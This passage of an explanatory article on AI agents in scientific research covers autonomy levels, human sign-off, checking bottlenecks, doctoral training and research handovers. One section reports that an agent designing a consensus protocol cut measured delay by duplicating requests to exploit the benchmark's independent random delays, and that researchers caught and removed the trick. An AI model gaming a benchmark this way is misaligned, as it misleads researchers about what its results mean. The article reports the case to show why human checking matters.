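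Someone who has followed the table can start designing new experiments without Melvin. Krenn and colleagues extended the scheme to more photons and more dimensions, and recognised a common laboratory source of photon pairs as a special case. They expected the new technique to produce the three-photon state much more efficiently than Melvin's design. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) later applied the idea to photons that are in separate places and never meet.

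Physicists also found that they could describe such set-ups as graphs, which turned some questions about experiments into questions in mathematics. Researchers have since given some of these questions back to machines. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger States* (2026) reports a limit on these states, discovered by the AI system AlphaProof Nexus.

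A language model can now help find regularities in search results, which Krenn's group did by eye. For *Automated search for highly contextual Kochen-Specker proofs* (2026), physicists ran their own search program and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to look for regularities in its output. The model found one that the physicists reformulated and proved as a theorem.

### Who chooses, who stops and who signs?

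Projects from 2026 divide the work between machine and researcher in different ways. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a team of agents that analyses economic data and writes papers, while a person decides at two points. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reproduced and extended a simulation of particle collisions.

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, distinguish five levels of AI use in mathematics and machine learning. At level 0, a researcher uses no AI. At level 1 the AI answers questions, at level 2 it writes code or text that the researcher reviews, and at level 3 it carries out one task at a time. At level 4 it runs a whole series of experiments from a research plan. The last column of the table describes level 4:

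| | Economics | Particle physics | Mathematics and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | A researcher, from a list that agents write | A researcher | A researcher, though the agent may refine the plan |
| Who may stop the work? | A researcher, before the analysis and before publication | A researcher, who must approve each major step | A researcher, at any time |
| Who signs the interpretation? | A researcher approves a text that agents wrote | A researcher selects the claims and revises the interpretation | A researcher, after checking the agent's report |
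| Recorded human time | None | None | None |

In one HLER run, a researcher asked for a study of work among rural women in China. The agents proposed eight questions, and the researcher chose whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap. The agents then ran the regressions, wrote the paper and revised it over three rounds. A typical run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs between $0.80 and $1.50.

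Deciding whether to publish is harder than these figures suggest. The main regression compared each person with themselves at different times, so its estimate for education was based only on people whose education changed between survey rounds. Most adults have finished their education, so this is probably a small and unusual group.

An automated reviewer objected to the study's design, and its score for that criterion rose from 3.2 to 5.8 out of 10 after the revisions. But the reviewer ran on the same language model as the writer, a weakness Zhu and Wang acknowledge. The researcher still has to decide whether the estimate answers the question.

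The particle physicists kept tighter control. They first told the agent to read the available material, list anything ambiguous and stop before running a simulation. Later they approved each large run and froze the definitions before comparing the results with the published ones. The agent reproduced four published values to within 2%. Gao and colleagues did not record the researchers' active time, so they make no claim about a speed-up. They propose that future studies count the validated questions answered per researcher-hour.

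Zimmer and colleagues found that their agents kept stopping to ask whether they should continue, so they instructed them to finish everything that didn't need a person before reporting. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours without intervention. They point out that an agent working this way may pursue an unproductive direction for too long. Requiring frequent approval takes more of the researcher's time but wastes less of the machine's, and it makes sense if a mistake would be expensive or hard to notice later.

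A researcher and an AI can also share the choice of question. In *From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a researcher began with only a broad intuition about quantum algorithms. AI turned it into a map of possible problems, and the researcher picked one that fitted the intuition and connected with a mathematical identity they already knew.

In all three projects, a person takes responsibility for what the results mean. In their review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and being accountable for them. But signing off on the work doesn't show that a person understands it. Under Heidari and Mohseni's test, the scientific community must also be able to defend the work without the machine.

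### Fast results and slow checking

AI can save a laboratory time and still add to its backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory used to generate and test ten hypotheses a month. With AI, it generates 20 and tests 13. It now tests 30% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by seven every month. When some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

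A growing backlog of ideas can help a laboratory choose better ones, but choosing takes time. When Krenn asked more than 100 researchers to rate research ideas that an AI system had written for them, about a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5, according to Quanta Magazine, and most scored 1. A researcher would therefore have to read about four ideas to find one worth considering.

Checking a finished result can take much longer than producing it. *The quantum supremum of the I₃₃₂₂ Bell inequality is not attained* (2026) began when its author gave a conjecture to OpenAI's Codex on 25 July. The first complete proof appeared about three hours after the author told Codex that it had given up too early. But the proof was full of terms, such as "heteroclinic orbits" and "domain wall", that specialists would not have recognised. Much of the remaining work was making the proof readable,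 with Claude as "translator and hostile referee". The paper came out in August, so the remaining work took between one and five weeks, though not necessarily full-time.

The problem grows with the number of results. At HLER's speed, one computer could produce about 19 to 24 draft papers in an eight-hour day. If each draft takes three hours to read carefully, a day's output would take 57 to 72 hours.

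People also need to check whether a good score means what it seems to mean. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used an agent to design a protocol that lets distant computers agree on the order of commands. The search took about 24 hours and cost about $199. At one point, the agent reduced the measured delay by sending each request twice over separate connections and using whichever copy arrived first.

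The trick worked because the benchmark drew a new random delay for each connection. If delays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 milliseconds, one request takes 5 milliseconds on average, but the faster of two independent requests takes only 3.3. On a real network, two connections to the same place may well slow down together. The researchers found the trick and removed it before the final evaluation. A Lean proof would not have caught it, because the proof covered the protocol's safety, not whether the benchmark was realistic. People also had to check that the proof and the program used the same protocol.

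AI can do some of this checking, as Claude did for the proof about the Bell inequality. But Burgelin and colleagues conclude that the person in charge still needs to be an expert in the field, which raises the question of how people will become experts.

### Training without routine calculation

Young researchers have traditionally learned a field by doing its routine work. Gao and colleagues note that in particle physics, building and repairing long chains of software can take up much of a doctorate or postdoc. They see this mostly as time that agents could free for science. But many physicists also learn from this work what can go wrong in an analysis, and they need that knowledge to judge an agent's work.

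The same difficulty arises in theoretical physics with calculations. GPT-6 Astra can now solve nearly all the problems in TheoPhysEval. Most of them involve adapting a known calculation to a new case, the kind of problem a supervisor might once have given a student.

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, has paused taking on doctoral students. His caution is understandable, since a doctorate takes about five years and some physicists expect the best theorist in the world to be a machine by then. But if many supervisors did the same to protect students from a bad career choice, they could worsen the shortage of experts able to check what the machines produce.

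A student can still do a calculation that a machine has already done, just as music students play pieces that others have recorded. Students could work through a problem by hand and then compare their answer with the machine's. They would get immediate feedback, and sometimes the machine would be wrong. The exercise itself would cost very little, but universities and funders would have to be willing to pay for the time students spend on work that no longer produces a publishable result.

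Another approach is to train students as reviewers. José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London, who tested Google's AI co-scientist, asked their doctoral students and postdocs to go through the ideas it generated. This teaches them to compare hypotheses, but a student who has never run an experiment may not see why an attractive idea would fail in the laboratory. There is little direct evidence on whether reviewing can replace doing the work, and it will take years to find out, because today's students have not yet supervised research of their own.

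### What a good handover contains

A researcher who receives a machine's report should also receive the data, the code, the failed attempts and the rival explanations. The evidence for including each of these comes from individual projects, and mostly from people who built or used the tools. A better test would be to plant an error in a finding, give some researchers only the report and others all the material, and compare how often and how quickly each group caught the error.

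People can use the data to check whether an effect is real. In the particle-physics project, the agent's first analysis, of only 1,000 simulated collisions, found that one step in the simulated detector seemed to change the measured quantity by 0.661. With the final definitions, the same 1,000 collisions gave 0.235 ± 0.273, and the full set of 200,000 gave 0.043 ± 0.019. Someone who had received only the first number would have believed in an effect 15 times too large. Gao and colleagues published the full set, the random seeds and the code so that others can repeat the analysis.

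When a paper's text is unclear, its code shows what was done. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) describes how several AI systems tried to reproduce a published method for sorting quantum states into groups and got different results from the original. The original paper did not specify whether to score the groups separately for each circuit depth or all together. An auditing agent found the scoring method in the original code, along with a second difference in the method. Experts then decided which version later attempts should use.

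Readable intermediate steps also help. Melvin calculated with symbols instead of bare numbers, which Krenn and colleagues considered important for examining its solutions.

Failed attempts show where an idea stops working. In one project by Zimmer and colleagues, an agent ran 24 experiments on compressing language models, and nine had negative results. These results showed that several elaborate methods did not help because the standard method already corrected the errors they were meant to fix.

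A useful record of a failure includes enough detail for someone else to tell whether the idea or the code was at fault. Another method in the same project looked hopeless at first, with an error of 437. The cause was a bug, and the error fell to 9.22 after the agent fixed it.

To judge a statistical result, people also need to know how many questions the system tried. If the agents in the HLER example had tested all eight of their questions and none of the effects were real, there would have been a 34% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. HLER logs the questions the researcher did not choose, but this solves only part of the problem because its agents look at correlations in the data before they write the questions, and so may already favour those that look promising.

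Rival explanations keep a reader from accepting the first plausible one. The particle physicists' agent was investigating why the simulated detector discarded certain muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. One obvious explanation was that these muons were close to jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. But for 37.5% of the muons, the nearest "jet" was exactly zero distance away, because the software had counted the muon itself as part of a jet.

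The agent therefore measured the distance to the original quarks instead. Only 8.6% of the closest muons survived the selection, compared with 97% to 98% of those far away. The main idea was roughly right, but the first test of it was invalid. Someone who sees both tests can avoid the same mistake in the next analysis.

A complete package can be too long to read, so it also needs a short guide that links each claim to its evidence, as Kosmos's reports do. Zimmer and colleagues have their agents grade every claim as verified, partially verified or unverified, so a researcher with little time can start with the unverified claims that the conclusion depends on.
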